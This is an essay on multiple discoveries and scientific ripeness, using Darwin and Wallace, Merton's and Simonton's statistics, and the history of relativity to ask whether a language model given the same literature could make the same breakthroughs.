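# Can AI research automation be forecast from the ingredients of discovery?

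## What does it mean for a discovery to be ripe?

A multiple discovery, or "multiple", is a discovery that two or more people or teams make independently. The best-known multiple in biology is natural selection, the theory that species change because the individuals best suited to their surroundings tend to survive and breed. Charles Darwin had the idea in October 1838 and spent almost twenty years collecting evidence for it without publishing. Alfred Russel Wallace, a younger naturalist collecting specimens in the Malay Archipelago, had the same idea in February 1858. Wallace (1909) recalled in *Acceptance Speech on Receiving the Darwin-Wallace Medal* that he thought it out in a few hours, wrote it down and sent it to Darwin, all within a week. "I never saw a more striking coincidence," Darwin wrote in *To Charles Lyell*, his letter to the geologist who had warned him that somebody might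 publish first. Even Wallace's terms matched the headings of Darwin's chapters. The two men had corresponded before, but Darwin wrote in a second letter *To Charles Lyell* a week later that he did not believe Wallace had got his views from anything in their letters.

A discovery is ripe when all its necessary ingredients exist, so that a competent searcher could now make it. The ingredients are whatever the discovery depends on: earlier results, data, instruments, methods, and a recognised problem. When two people arrive separately at the same theory, it may have been ripe, and a third person might have found it if neither had lived. If discoveries come once their ingredients are in place, would an AI system with the same literature reach the same breakthroughs? And if it would, can anyone forecast from those ingredients when AI will automate research?

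### The ripe-ingredients view and the heroic theory

In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. He traced the main elements of this ripe-ingredients view to Francis Bacon, some 350 years earlier, and listed Macaulay, Engels and Einstein among the many people who had since reached it independently. In a passage from two years before, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, an essay on his work, Merton went further. He argued that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning discoveries made independently by more than one person, and that the ones needing special explanation are the "singletons", which only one person ever made.

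People often say the same of inventions. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented incandescent lamps in 1879. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, uses the pair to show how a sociologist would argue that the lamp was "in the air" and would have appeared under some other name if neither man had been born. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on the history of technology, goes further and claims that once the supporting technology exists, the next step will emerge "as if on cue".

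The rival view, the heroic theory, holds that great discoveries depend on rare individuals, without whom science would have gone much more slowly or in a different direction. Merton thought that the two theories conflict only when their supporters push them to extremes. On his account, others would eventually have made each of a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken a considerable number of lesser scientists to make them all. Part of his evidence is that undoubted geniuses repeatedly made discoveries that others made independently. This compromise is sensible, but it weakens the ripe-ingredients view more than it first appears to. If one Newton does the work of forty competent people, how soon a ripe discovery arrives depends on whether a Newton, or the forty, happen to be working on it.

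In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, the molecular geneticist Stent (1972) reported that most of the scientists he asked believed somebody else would have found the double-helix structure of DNA if James Watson and Francis Crick had never existed. He compared this view of science to picking wild strawberries in a public park, where someone else is sure to find tomorrow the berries that one person misses today. Stent knew the people who had been working on DNA, and he guessed that without Watson and Crick the structure would have been found piecemeal, over many months or years. One person might have seen that the molecule has two strands, another that hydrogen bonds hold them together, and others how the chemical units pair up and how the molecule copies itself. Several more might have published incorrect structures.

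This is a rather mild objection to ripeness, since it concedes that the discovery would have come fairly soon. It is a stronger objection to the phrase "the same discovery". Five partial papers by five people are not equivalent to the Watson and Crick paper, and Stent remarks that multiples are rarely, if ever, identical in detail. For example, Darwin's version drew on twenty years of evidence, whereas Wallace's took one week.

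Ripeness also concerns only whether a discovery can be made, not how other scientists receive it. In 1944 Oswald Avery and two colleagues showed that DNA carries hereditary information in bacteria, but for eight years geneticists could do very little with the finding. Stent calls a discovery premature if its implications can't be connected to generally accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. Avery's result was premature in this sense, but it was also ripe, because he had everything he needed to reach it.

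### Four kinds of ingredient

Merton's ingredients of discovery were knowledge, tools and attention. To compare people with machines, it helps to divide these more finely into published results, data and instruments, unwritten know-how, and a recognised problem.

Wallace left an unusually good list of the ingredients for natural selection, because he asked himself why he and Darwin had succeeded where better-known thinkers had failed. The published result was Thomas Malthus's book on population, which both men had read and which describes the checks that keep numbers down. The data were specimens and observations from years of travel in some of the richest parts of the natural world. The know-how was a collector's eye for tiny differences between similar creatures, which both had trained as young beetle-hunters. Wallace believed this mattered most of all, and called it a "child-like" interest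 that people often despised as unscientific. The problem was how species come into existence, which "haunted" them both.

It is less clear whether anyone else recognised that problem, and the two discoverers disagreed about it. Wallace described a race in which all the philosophical biologists of the age were more or less engaged. Darwin, in the passage of his autobiography that The Victorian Web reprints, doubted that the subject had been "in the air", because he had sounded out many naturalists and never met one who seemed to doubt that species were permanent. He did grant that naturalists already knew countless well-observed facts that a suitable theory could accommodate. Both men were looking back over many years, so neither account is strong evidence. But if Darwin was right, few naturalists recognised the problem even though the relevant facts were widely known.

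Published results count as an ingredient only for people who have access to them. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians worked in partial isolation from each other. Clancy's review of research on independent discovery, *How common is independent discovery?*, includes a story that the American mathematician Persi Diaconis told in 1990. Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it, but Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on problems of that kind.

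The role of know-how in discovery is easiest to see in laboratory work. In 1946 Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum discovered that two strains of bacteria can combine their genes, a form of sex. *Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986), written by a sociologist and one of the discoverers, reconstructs how it happened. By July 1945 Lederberg, then a medical student in New York, had a detailed research plan and laboratory space there. He and his mentor still thought it worthwhile for him to join Tatum at Yale, partly for Tatum's experience in microbial biochemistry and partly for better access to research materials. He arrived in March 1946, and the pair saw the effect early in May. Someone with only the plan would have had the idea but lacked some of the experience and access to materials that Lederberg went to Yale to get.

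### What a language model has to work with

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Its makers train it on a huge amount of text, including books, web pages, scientific papers and computer code, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the predictions are good. With further training, the model can answer questions and follow instructions. The chatbots ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training text is meant to end, but later material can slip in because web pages change and sometimes carry the wrong date.

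An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools, such as a search engine, a computer for running programs, or laboratory equipment. The model writes an instruction, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next instruction. This loop continues until the task is finished or somebody stops it.

A language model receives mainly one of the four kinds of ingredient, published results, and far more of them than any person could read. It gets data only if somebody has put them into text, which leaves out most of what is in museum drawers and freezers. An agent can do better because it can analyse a data set or, with the right equipment, run an experiment to get new data. The model also gets know-how that people have written down in laboratory protocols or on internet forums, but much of what a good experimenter knows is never recorded because nobody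 thinks to write it down.

The person who prompts a model usually supplies the recognised problem. Someone who asks a model whether bacteria exchange genes, for example, has already given it the problem that bacteriologists failed to recognise for decades.

A rediscovery test assesses whether a model could have made a known discovery by hiding the result and scoring the model on whether it reaches that result. Hiding the result is called masking, and testers do it either by withholding the paper that reported the result or by choosing a result newer than the model's knowledge cutoff. Withholding the paper achieves little if the training text already discussed its findings, so testers often prefer recent results. For the same reason, some people would go further and train a model only on text from before a great discovery, as in the proposed "Einstein test" for general relativity.

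### Possible, likely, or within one searcher's reach

People who say that a discovery "would have been made anyway" may have any of these claims in mind:

- It was possible at that date, because the ingredients existed.
- It was likely soon, because enough people were looking in the right place.
- A particular searcher, such as Thomas Huxley or a language model, would have made it.

A discovery can be likely soon even if each person searching for it will probably fail. Suppose a hundred people work on a problem independently, and each has a 2% chance of solving it within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. With ten people, the discovery is still possible, but the chance that anyone makes it that year drops to about 18%.

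Merton argued that a discovery is inevitable only under certain conditions. Nobody has properly identified them, he wrote, because we usually know about the scientists who made a discovery and seldom about those who worked on the same problem and failed. He therefore objected to funding bodies that wanted to stop scientists from duplicating each other's work. If a funder cuts the number of scientists working on a problem far enough, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

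The discovery of bacterial sex seems to have been possible long before it was likely. Zuckerman and Lederberg call a discovery postmature if scientists could have made it earlier with the methods they had, and would have understood it and seen why it mattered. They judge that the experiment was technically feasible by 1908, when Browning used drug resistance to select particular microbes, an early version of the method Lederberg and Tatum used almost forty years later. Bacteriologists had classed bacteria as "fission fungi", organisms that reproduce only by splitting, and they attributed reports of variation to contaminated cultures. Geneticists preferred larger organisms, in which they could easily see the results of a cross. Even someone who looked for bacterial sex might have missed it, since only about 5% of *E. coli* strains show the effect with the techniques of 1946. The 1908 date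 is a judgement in hindsight, as Zuckerman and Lederberg admit of all such cases, and Lederberg was judging his own discovery. Even so, a delay of decades is hard to reconcile with the idea that discoveries are made as soon as they become possible.

The claim about a particular searcher is a separate one, because an able person can miss a discovery that is well within reach. Wallace named Huxley, Herbert Spencer, Robert Chambers and Lyell as men of great intellect who missed natural selection. He thought they missed it because none had the collector's turn of mind and other lines of research had absorbed them early in life. The chemist Linus Pauling said he could have found the alpha helix, a common shape in proteins, with a few hours' work eleven years before he did, but he had been busy with other things.

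Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, offers a way to write this down. He treats every discovery as a new combination of existing ideas and gives each combination three numbers between 0 and 1. The first, p, is the probability that the scientist comes up with the combination at the outset; u is how useful it turns out to be; and v is how much the scientist knew about its usefulness beforehand. The creativity of the combination is then

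c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v).

A solution that works perfectly still scores close to zero if it was the obvious thing to try or if the scientist already knew it would work. When v is low, the scientist has to test the idea, in an experiment or at least in thought, because having the idea does not show that it is right.

Simonton defines p for one scientist at one moment. This matters for ripeness because p can differ between scientists who have access to the same books and facts. The idea that survival sorts varieties might have a high p for a beetle collector who has just remembered Malthus and a tiny one for an anatomist such as Huxley. Nobody has measured p for Huxley, and the formula is a definition rather than a finding. Simonton also cites a study that broke down all of a hundred great discoveries and a hundred inventions into combinations of earlier ideas. That fits the ripe-ingredients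 view but is weak support for it, because a historian who already knows the discovery can nearly always find earlier ideas that combine to produce it.

In a rediscovery test, one model searches for one hidden result. If the model finds it without help from the hidden answer, the discovery was possible with the ingredients the tester supplied. A failure is harder to interpret, because the discovery may have been ripe but the model poorly suited to finding it, as Huxley was to finding natural selection. How soon the discovery was likely to be made depends on how many others were looking and whether they had noticed that there was anything to find.

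## How strong is the historical evidence that discoveries are inevitable?

The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published the best-known early count of multiples, "Are Inventions Inevitable?", in 1922. They listed about 150 from histories of the sciences, including both inventions and discoveries. Merton credits their list with firmly establishing the ripe-ingredients view in sociology. His own 1961 paper, "Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery", reported 264 multiples, of which 179 were made by two people, 51 by three, and 34 by four to nine. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) reports that Simonton later found 1,434 multiples in a decade of searching by hand.

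We can't turn these counts into a rate, because nobody knows how many discoveries Ogburn, Thomas or Merton would have had to look through to find them. Merton also defined multiples loosely, counting a discovery even if the second person made it years after the first, so long as they didn't know about the earlier work. *Re-inventing Willis*, a survey of rediscovered mathematical models, gives the example of the branching process, which describes how things like family names or chain reactions spread or die out. Bienaymé and Cournot had it in the 1840s, Galton and Watson found it again in the 1870s, Fisher in 1922, and several others by 1947. The idea clearly didn't depend on any one person, but we can't tell from the rediscoveries when the first discovery should have been expected.

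### What chance alone would produce

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed that chance could explain the counts of discoveries made independently by more than one person. He imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. On average, one person reaches for each apple, but several people reach for some apples and nobody reaches for others.

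The Poisson distribution describes this situation. If ripe discoveries have μ independent finders on average, the share with exactly k finders is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

When μ is 1, about 368 of every 1,000 ripe discoveries have no finder, 368 have one, 184 have two, and 80 have three or more. That makes 264 multiples, which happens to be the number in Merton's collection, so we can compare the two directly.

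| Independent finders | Expected among 1,000 ripe discoveries | Merton's collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | not collected |
| One | 368 | not collected |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four or five | 18 | 23 |
| Six or more | fewer than 1 | 11 |

The Poisson distribution closely fits the numbers of doublets and triplets, which make up most of the collection. In *Abstracts 1-199*, the summaries of his own papers, Simonton reports that it accounts for almost all the variation in both Merton's list and Ogburn and Thomas's. In a further test on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he found the most support for chance as the explanation, less for the spirit of the times, and the least for genius.

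The chance model changes what multiples are evidence for, because under it they should turn up regularly even if no individual searcher is likely to make the discovery. For example, if a hundred people each have an independent 1% chance of success, an average of one will succeed, and there is a 26% chance that at least two will.

The model also implies that people miss more than a third of ripe discoveries, at least for a time. This is hard to reconcile with inevitability, and Simonton concluded that scientific progress is to a large extent indeterminate. But the 368 missed discoveries are an extrapolation, since a list of multiples can't include discoveries that nobody made. Simonton later ran six computer simulations that added complications such as scientists telling each other about their successes and failures. All six produced the same distribution of doublets, triplets and so on, but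 the number of discoveries that nobody made differed between them. We therefore can't determine from Merton's data whether the missing share is a third or something quite different.

Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected that the simple model ignores communication. Once somebody publishes a discovery, others stop looking for it, so each success should make another less likely. They proposed a modified Poisson distribution with a parameter for this effect. Simonton replied that the parameter is close to zero in all three main collections and has the wrong sign, since one success is associated with slightly more successes afterwards. He added that their version, like his, implies that more than a third of discoveries are never made.

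The bottom row of the table is a bigger problem for the simple Poisson model. Merton found eleven discoveries with six or more finders, but the model predicts fewer than one. Li and colleagues found the same long tail in Merton's collection, in Simonton's, in 880 cases from protein research, and in their own data. They conclude that the model is wrong but that Merton was right about inevitability.

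The second half of that conclusion doesn't follow. A long tail most likely arises because some problems attract far more searchers than others. Suppose that half of a thousand ripe discoveries have 1.8 finders on average and the other half have 0.2. The overall average is still one, but about 492 discoveries have no finder, compared with 368 if every discovery had the same average. For any given average, people miss more discoveries when attention is uneven.

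### How often researchers make the same discovery today

Clancy's main complaint about the classic lists is the denominator problem. They show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often it happens. So he looks for fields where somebody has recorded the discoveries made only once as well as those made more than once.

| What the researchers counted | Where and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
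| Scientists who said a rival had already beaten them on their current project | Survey of 1,947 academics, 1966 | 1.2% |
| Proteins whose structure more than one team was independently working out | Protein Data Bank, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Lasting new technical terms that two or more papers introduced in the same year | Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6% |
| "Paper twins", which later authors repeatedly cite side by side | PubMed, a database of 29.3 million papers | about 0.03% |
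| Official disputes over who invented something first | US patents, decisions of 1998–2014 | 0.02% |

The protein figure is probably the best of these. Structural biologists deposit almost every finished structure in one databank, usually before they publish, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams were working on closely related proteins, even if neither knew about the other. The survey figure agrees with it fairly well. If the scientists were on average halfway through their projects, the 1.2% who had been beaten so far implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. In the same survey, 63% said that a rival had beaten them at least once in their career. That is compatible with a 2.5% risk per project, because someone who runs forty such projects has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

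The figure for new terms is too high because one author can introduce a word in two papers. Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible. The figure for paper twins is too low because the algorithm that found the 10,927 pairs could detect only papers with at least five citations and needed the full text of at least three later papers that cite both. The patent figure is low even on generous assumptions. Until 2013, the US patent office held a proceeding called an interference when two applicants claimed substantially the same invention. Clancy counts all 1,329 decisions as genuine multiples, although the office found no overlap in some of them, and compares them with 6.3 million patents.

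All of these rates are far below the 42% that the Poisson model gives when each discovery has an average of one finder. In that model, people make 632 of every 1,000 ripe discoveries, and 264 of those are multiples. To get a rate of 3%, the average number of finders has to drop to about 0.06, which means people miss roughly 94% of ripe discoveries. I wouldn't take the 94% literally, since the calculation assumes all ideas are equally attractive and counts only rivals who made the discovery before they heard about it.

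 That figure is best read as a sign that Merton's collection describes famous discoveries and not research in general.

Clancy does a similar calculation over twenty years. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody does over those twenty years is between 54% and 67%. On these numbers, nobody else would publish the ideas in most ordinary papers in that time.

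Important discoveries seem closer to inevitable than others, because more people look for them. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only what scientists could have known before they started. More teams worked on the promising structures, and the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being published each year, it has a 12% chance of still being unpublished after twenty years. Clancy assumed the 10% rather than measuring it, but it seems right that important ideas are found sooner. The view that discoveries follow once their ingredients are available is weaker for ideas that look important only in hindsight, because few people search for them beforehand.

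Merton explained the shortage of multiples differently, arguing that many singletons are multiples that were cut short. In his view, scientists worry about priority because they know that rivals are close behind, and the rivals give up once the first paper appears. The historian Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments, but it means that almost any singleton could be classified as a multiple that was cut short.

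Patents offer a partial test. In 2000 the US patent office began publishing most applications after 18 months, instead of waiting until it granted the patent. Applications that clashed with earlier pending ones then fell by 5–15%. So earlier publication prevents some duplication, but not much, at least among inventors, who may not read each other's applications carefully.

### When are two discoveries the same?

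The number of multiples depends on how strictly one defines "the same" discovery. *Multiple Discovery* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, counts any case in which two people produce a "similar" theory, form, model or invention. *Re-inventing Willis* requires the same result by the same method, so it treats two closely related models by Udny Yule and Herbert Simon as different discoveries because their mathematics differs. Even by this standard, almost everything in its table was rediscovered at least twice, but this is weak evidence that rediscovery is common, because the table only covers rediscoveries.

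Li and colleagues take a position in between, which they call functional equivalence. They count two papers as the same discovery if both build on the same earlier work and replace it as the answer to the same problem. Their example is Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who in 1936 and 1937 each reformulated Kurt Gödel's results about the limits of mathematical proof. Church used a notation for functions, the lambda calculus, and Turing used an imaginary machine. The papers look nothing alike, but their definitions of computability pick out exactly the same functions. Relativity also has near-multiples that raise the question of what counts as the same discovery.

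To find such cases in bulk, Li and colleagues use the disruption index,

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ).

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. A high D means that later authors cite the new paper instead of the earlier work it cites. Li and colleagues took 12,564 highly cited papers with D above 0.2 and treated those with the same most-cited reference as multiples.

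This is a clever way to avoid relying on hand-made lists, but it only loosely tests whether two discoveries are the same. Li and colleagues point out that a disruptive paper and its most-cited reference share a field label 62% of the time, against 1.5% for random pairs. But the labels are as broad as "Molecular Biology", and two molecular biologists can overtake the same paper with quite different findings. The index can also miss real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) explains that if one twin paper cites the other, the index treats the cited paper as a predecessor. A single missing citation can move a paper's score from −1 to 1.

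Defenders of inevitability can reasonably reply that the differences often don't matter. Computer science would have gone ahead with Church's definition if Turing had never written his paper. But this reply weakens their claim. It implies only that somebody would have found a definition, not that somebody would have written Turing's paper, with the machine that made the idea easy to picture. The weaker claim is enough to forecast a general advance, but not a particular idea.

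### Did the discoverers help each other?

On the ripe-ingredients view, two people who read the same books reach the same result because they have the same ingredients. Their agreement is weak evidence for that view only if one of them also had hints about the other's answer. For example, James Watson had seen one of Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photographs before he and Francis Crick built their model of the double helix. Their paper and the one by Franklin and Raymond Gosling are therefore poor evidence of independent discovery, although Li and colleagues describe Franklin and Gosling as having proposed the structure independently.

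Henry Cavendish is a much better case. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts from Merton that Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished, and that other scientists made the same discoveries without knowing about his work. Because nobody had seen his results, these scientists can't have picked up hints from them.

*Progression of the Inevitable* responds to the same worry with evidence from prehistory. People on different continents, with little or no contact, developed technologies in a similar order. This rules out copying, but some of the order is unavoidable, since nobody can make steel before learning to smelt iron. The dates also differ by thousands of years, so the comparison is much better evidence for a common order than for common timing.

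More recent evidence comes from wars. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and citations to work from the other side fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy reviews, compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that their subjects grew less similar with each year of fighting. Mathematics diverged in a similar way during the Cold War, when Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built up whole subfields in Moscow on which American mathematicians did comparatively little. When scientists stop hearing from each other, they seem to stop working on the same problems, and so they have fewer chances to make the same discoveries. However, this evidence concerns topics rather than particular discoveries, and the most important results may have reached the other side anyway.

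### Discoveries that came late

Bacterial sex was discovered 38 years after the discovery became technically feasible. One explanation is that an ingredient was still missing, because bacteriologists didn't recognise the problem. This kind of explanation is sometimes clearly right. In the early 1900s the French chemist Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, because a solution inside had dried into a film. He had invented shatterproof glass, but he put it in a cupboard and returned to it only later, when cars had created a need for it, according to Pievani's *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*

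This reply can explain any delay, because a historian can always find something afterwards that wasn't yet in place and call it the missing ingredient. The list of ingredients is useful for forecasting only if it is complete before the discovery.

The chance model gives a more definite answer, that long delays are normal. If a ripe discovery has a 3% chance of being made each year, half of all such discoveries will take 23 years or more, and about three in ten will take longer than 38. With a 10% chance each year, fewer than one in fifty would take longer than 38 years. The late discovery of bacterial sex is therefore very surprising only if many people were looking for it.

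Simonton's *Scientific Creativity* cites an analysis of a hundred major discoveries, which found that about a quarter depended on chance in some significant way. Alexander Fleming, for example, found penicillin because a mould contaminated one of his dishes while he was on holiday. Mould contaminates dishes in many laboratories, so somebody else might well have noticed the same thing eventually, but no list of ingredients could have predicted the year.

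Other discoveries were premature, as Avery's was, and only look late because scientists took so long to appreciate them. Biologists took more than a third of a century to appreciate Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity. Merton thought one benefit of several people announcing the same discovery was that it was less likely to get lost.

### A crowd of searchers and a single one

There is fairly good evidence that a large group of researchers will eventually solve a problem they recognise as important. If one of them drops out, another will probably solve it, perhaps in a different form and perhaps a decade or two later. The evidence suggests that ordinary results, and ideas whose importance nobody sees in advance, are not inevitable.

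We can learn very little from the record of multiple discoveries about how likely any one researcher was to succeed. If a hundred people each have a 1% chance of making each of 1,000 possible discoveries, the expected numbers made by no one, one person, two people, and three or more are about the 368, 368, 184 and 80 of the Poisson model. With ten people who each have a 10% chance, the numbers are 349, 387, 194 and 70, which would be hard to distinguish from the first set in a collection the size of Merton's. Adding ninety people with no chance to those ten would leave the expected numbers unchanged. A newcomer who has read everything those hundred people have read could therefore have a 10% chance or none.

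## Does it follow that an AI with the same literature would make the same discovery?

Somebody would probably have found natural selection without Darwin, so it is tempting to conclude that a language model with Darwin's library would have found it too. That conclusion follows only if four premises hold:

1. The written record contained all the ingredients.
2. Finding the right combination takes only ordinary competence and enough tries.
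3. The AI's tries cover the ground that people's tries would cover.
4. Somebody, or some program, can recognise the right candidate among the wrong ones.

Multiples mainly support the second premise, and only for problems that a field already thinks important. They offer little support for the others, because people who make the same discovery usually share far more than their reading. Darwin and Wallace, for example, had both collected beetles and travelled in the tropics. If an essential ingredient was never written down, both could still have had it, and nobody would notice it was missing from the literature until a searcher had only the literature to work from.

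If an ingredient were missing, the model would be roughly where Lederberg was before he went to Yale, with a good plan but not enough to carry it out. More tries wouldn't help, and the model would need an experiment or a person to supply what was missing. If the discovery took rare ability, the model might need far more tries than any budget would allow. If the model tends to try different ideas from the ones people try, it might make many discoveries but never this one. And if nobody can tell the right candidate from the wrong ones, the discovery could be in the model's output and still be of no use to anyone.

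### The odds for a field and the odds for one searcher

If each of n independent tries has a probability p of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 300 physicists work on a problem for ten years, and each has one chance in a thousand of solving it in any given year. Each physicist has only about a 1% chance of solving it in the decade, but the field makes 3,000 tries, so the chance that at least one physicist solves it is about 95% (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰).

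When p is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−np), so the field's chances depend almost entirely on np, which is 3 in this example. Three hundred tries at one in a hundred also give 95%, and thirty tries at one in ten give 96%. At best, we can infer np from history, but not the odds of each try.

A new kind of searcher has its own chance of success on each try, q, which may be unrelated to p. It needs about 3/q tries to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If q is one in a thousand, that is 3,000 tries, which is not many for a computer. If q is one in a million, it is three million tries, which may be feasible to generate but not to read. If q is zero, the searcher will never succeed.

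The formula also assumes that the tries are independent. Three hundred physicists differ in their training, reading and obsessions, whereas 300 runs of one language model all use the same internal numbers. Suppose a model has a 10% chance per try of making each of half of all ripe discoveries, and no chance of making the rest. Its average chance is 5%, for which the formula gives a hundred tries a more than 99% chance of success. But the model would make only about half of the discoveries, and more tries wouldn't get it the other half. Running one model many times is therefore a poor substitute for a field of researchers. The difference is one of degree, since people have shared blind spots too, as the bacteriologists did about sex in bacteria.

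### Zahavy's missing jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues in effect that q is zero for the deepest discoveries. His case study is general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory that explains gravity as the curvature of space and time.

The argument starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. E stands for sense experience and A for the axioms of a theory. A line marked J, for jump, goes from E up to A, since logic doesn't lead from experience to the axioms. From the axioms the scientist deduces particular statements, S, and checks them against experience.

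Zahavy matches the steps to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's three kinds of reasoning. Deduction applies a known rule to a known case, as when an astronomer uses Newton's law of gravity and Mercury's position tonight to work out where it will be next year. Induction finds a rule from many cases, for example by fitting an ellipse to a planet's recorded positions. Abduction invents a hypothesis to explain a surprising observation. Zahavy thinks that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but that they are "structurally incapable" of abduction.

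General relativity is a good case for this argument because so little data suggested it. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory was extremely accurate. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that an object's inertial mass (its resistance to being pushed) equals its gravitational mass (which determines how strongly gravity pulls on it). The one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. A program that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce, and it might well have explained Mercury's orbit by adding a planet rather than by revising the geometry of space and time.

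Einstein started from a thought experiment in which someone falling from a roof feels no gravity. Conversely, a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see everything she dropped reach the floor at the same rate, just as on Earth. Einstein concluded that the two situations are physically the same, which is now called the equivalence principle. Zahavy thinks that this depended on simulating a bodily sensation, and that a model trained on text has no such sensation. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can intervene, for example by cutting the cable of a lift.

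Zahavy also concedes that a modern language model, given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, could plausibly derive the rest of the theory. He grants too that an AI searching the literature for contradictions might have noticed that Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism clashed with Newton's mechanics. So his claim of impossibility applies only to a rather small part of the work, which is coming up with the equivalence principle and perhaps a few other starting assumptions.

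Zahavy's argument for that part is weaker than his title suggests. The equality of the two masses had been precisely measured and published, but nobody could explain it, so it would have belonged on any list of the unexplained coincidences of physics in 1907. There were also plenty of written descriptions of what falling is like. An experiment could test whether a model can put these together, but Zahavy doesn't report one. The claim that Einstein needed the sensation rests largely on his own recollections, and people's memories of how they got their best ideas are not very reliable.

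"Abduction" is also too broad a term for a blanket claim that models can't do it. Proposing Vulcan was itself an abduction, and a fairly routine one, since astronomers had found Neptune by the same reasoning. Zahavy accepts that ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a hidden rule from two to five examples, tests the logical part of the leap, but he says it leaves out the physical part. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) introduce a dedicated test of abduction in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* and describe language models' capacity for it as "poorly understood". That seems a fairer summary than "structurally incapable".

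### Abduction as search plus selection

The main alternative is that a jump is the result of a search that other people don't see. On this view, a scientist generates many hypotheses, works out what follows from each, discards the ones that fail, and publishes what is left. A machine could in principle do all of this, although it may need an enormous number of tries.

Einstein's route to special relativity, his 1905 theory of space, time and motion, looks quite like this. Darrigol (2005), in *The Genesis of the Theory of Relativity*, reconstructs it from letters and later recollections. In 1901 Einstein was still planning an experiment to detect motion through the ether, the invisible medium in which physicists thought light travelled. Later he gave up the ether and tried letting the speed of light depend on the speed of its source. That failed because light from an accelerating source could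 sometimes back up on itself. He also tried assuming that Maxwell's equations hold for every steadily moving observer, which seemed to contradict the ordinary rule for adding speeds. In spring 1905, during a conversation with his friend Michele Besso, he realized he could resolve the contradiction by redefining time.

In a letter that Holton (1966) quotes in *Influences on Einstein's Early Work in Relativity Theory*, Einstein said that only five or six weeks passed between the idea and the finished paper, but that he had been preparing the "arguments and building blocks" for years without reaching "the fundamental decision". Both sides can cite this letter, because the search was long, as the search view predicts, but Einstein also had most of the pieces for years before he could put them together.

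*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sketches how a machine might do the same. Existing proof-checking programs start from fixed axioms and verify that a conclusion follows. In the proposed system, an AI would instead suggest temporary axioms, such as a symmetry that nature might obey, and use algebra software to deduce testable consequences. When a consequence contradicted the data or another part of the theory, the system would change the axioms and try again. These contradictions would replace the prediction errors used in ordinary training, giving the system a way to improve even when the old theory fitted the data almost perfectly.

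This is a good answer to Zahavy's point about missing errors, but so far it is only a design. Shalyt and colleagues write that no AI had yet made a physics discovery based on a new principle or mathematical framework. They don't think this is due to a lack of creativity, and they cite AI's recent mathematical results as evidence. It is also unclear how large the search would be. The equivalence principle fits in one sentence, and a language model can produce thousands of sentences of that kind in an hour, but the number of possible sentences is astronomically larger.

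### How ripe was relativity?

Special relativity is one of the best examples of a ripe discovery. From 1895 to 1905, many physicists, including the leading ones of the time, were working on how light and electricity behave in moving bodies, and they offered incompatible solutions. Darrigol notes that several papers with titles similar to Einstein's had appeared in German journals shortly before his.

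Much of the mathematics was already in print. The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz published a set of equations in 1904 that relate measurements made by someone at rest to those made by someone moving at speed v. The equation for time, in its modern form, is

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²),

where x is position and c is the speed of light. Lorentz treated t′ as a mathematical aid. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré understood it as the time that moving clocks would show if people set them by exchanging light signals. But he still called it "apparent" time and reserved "true" time for clocks at rest in the ether. For Einstein, t′ was simply time, and there was no ether.

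Even the idea behind Einstein's step was available. Poincaré wrote in a 1902 book, which Einstein read, that there is no absolute time and that we have no direct intuition of whether two distant events happen at the same time. The editor of the 1904 German edition mentioned that a new time coordinate might depend on both the old time and position, as t′ does. Einstein later wrote that the theory was "ripe for discovery in 1905". *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity* (Giacomini, 2025) goes further and presents the theory as the "necessary expression" of a change that Maxwell's electrodynamics had already made.

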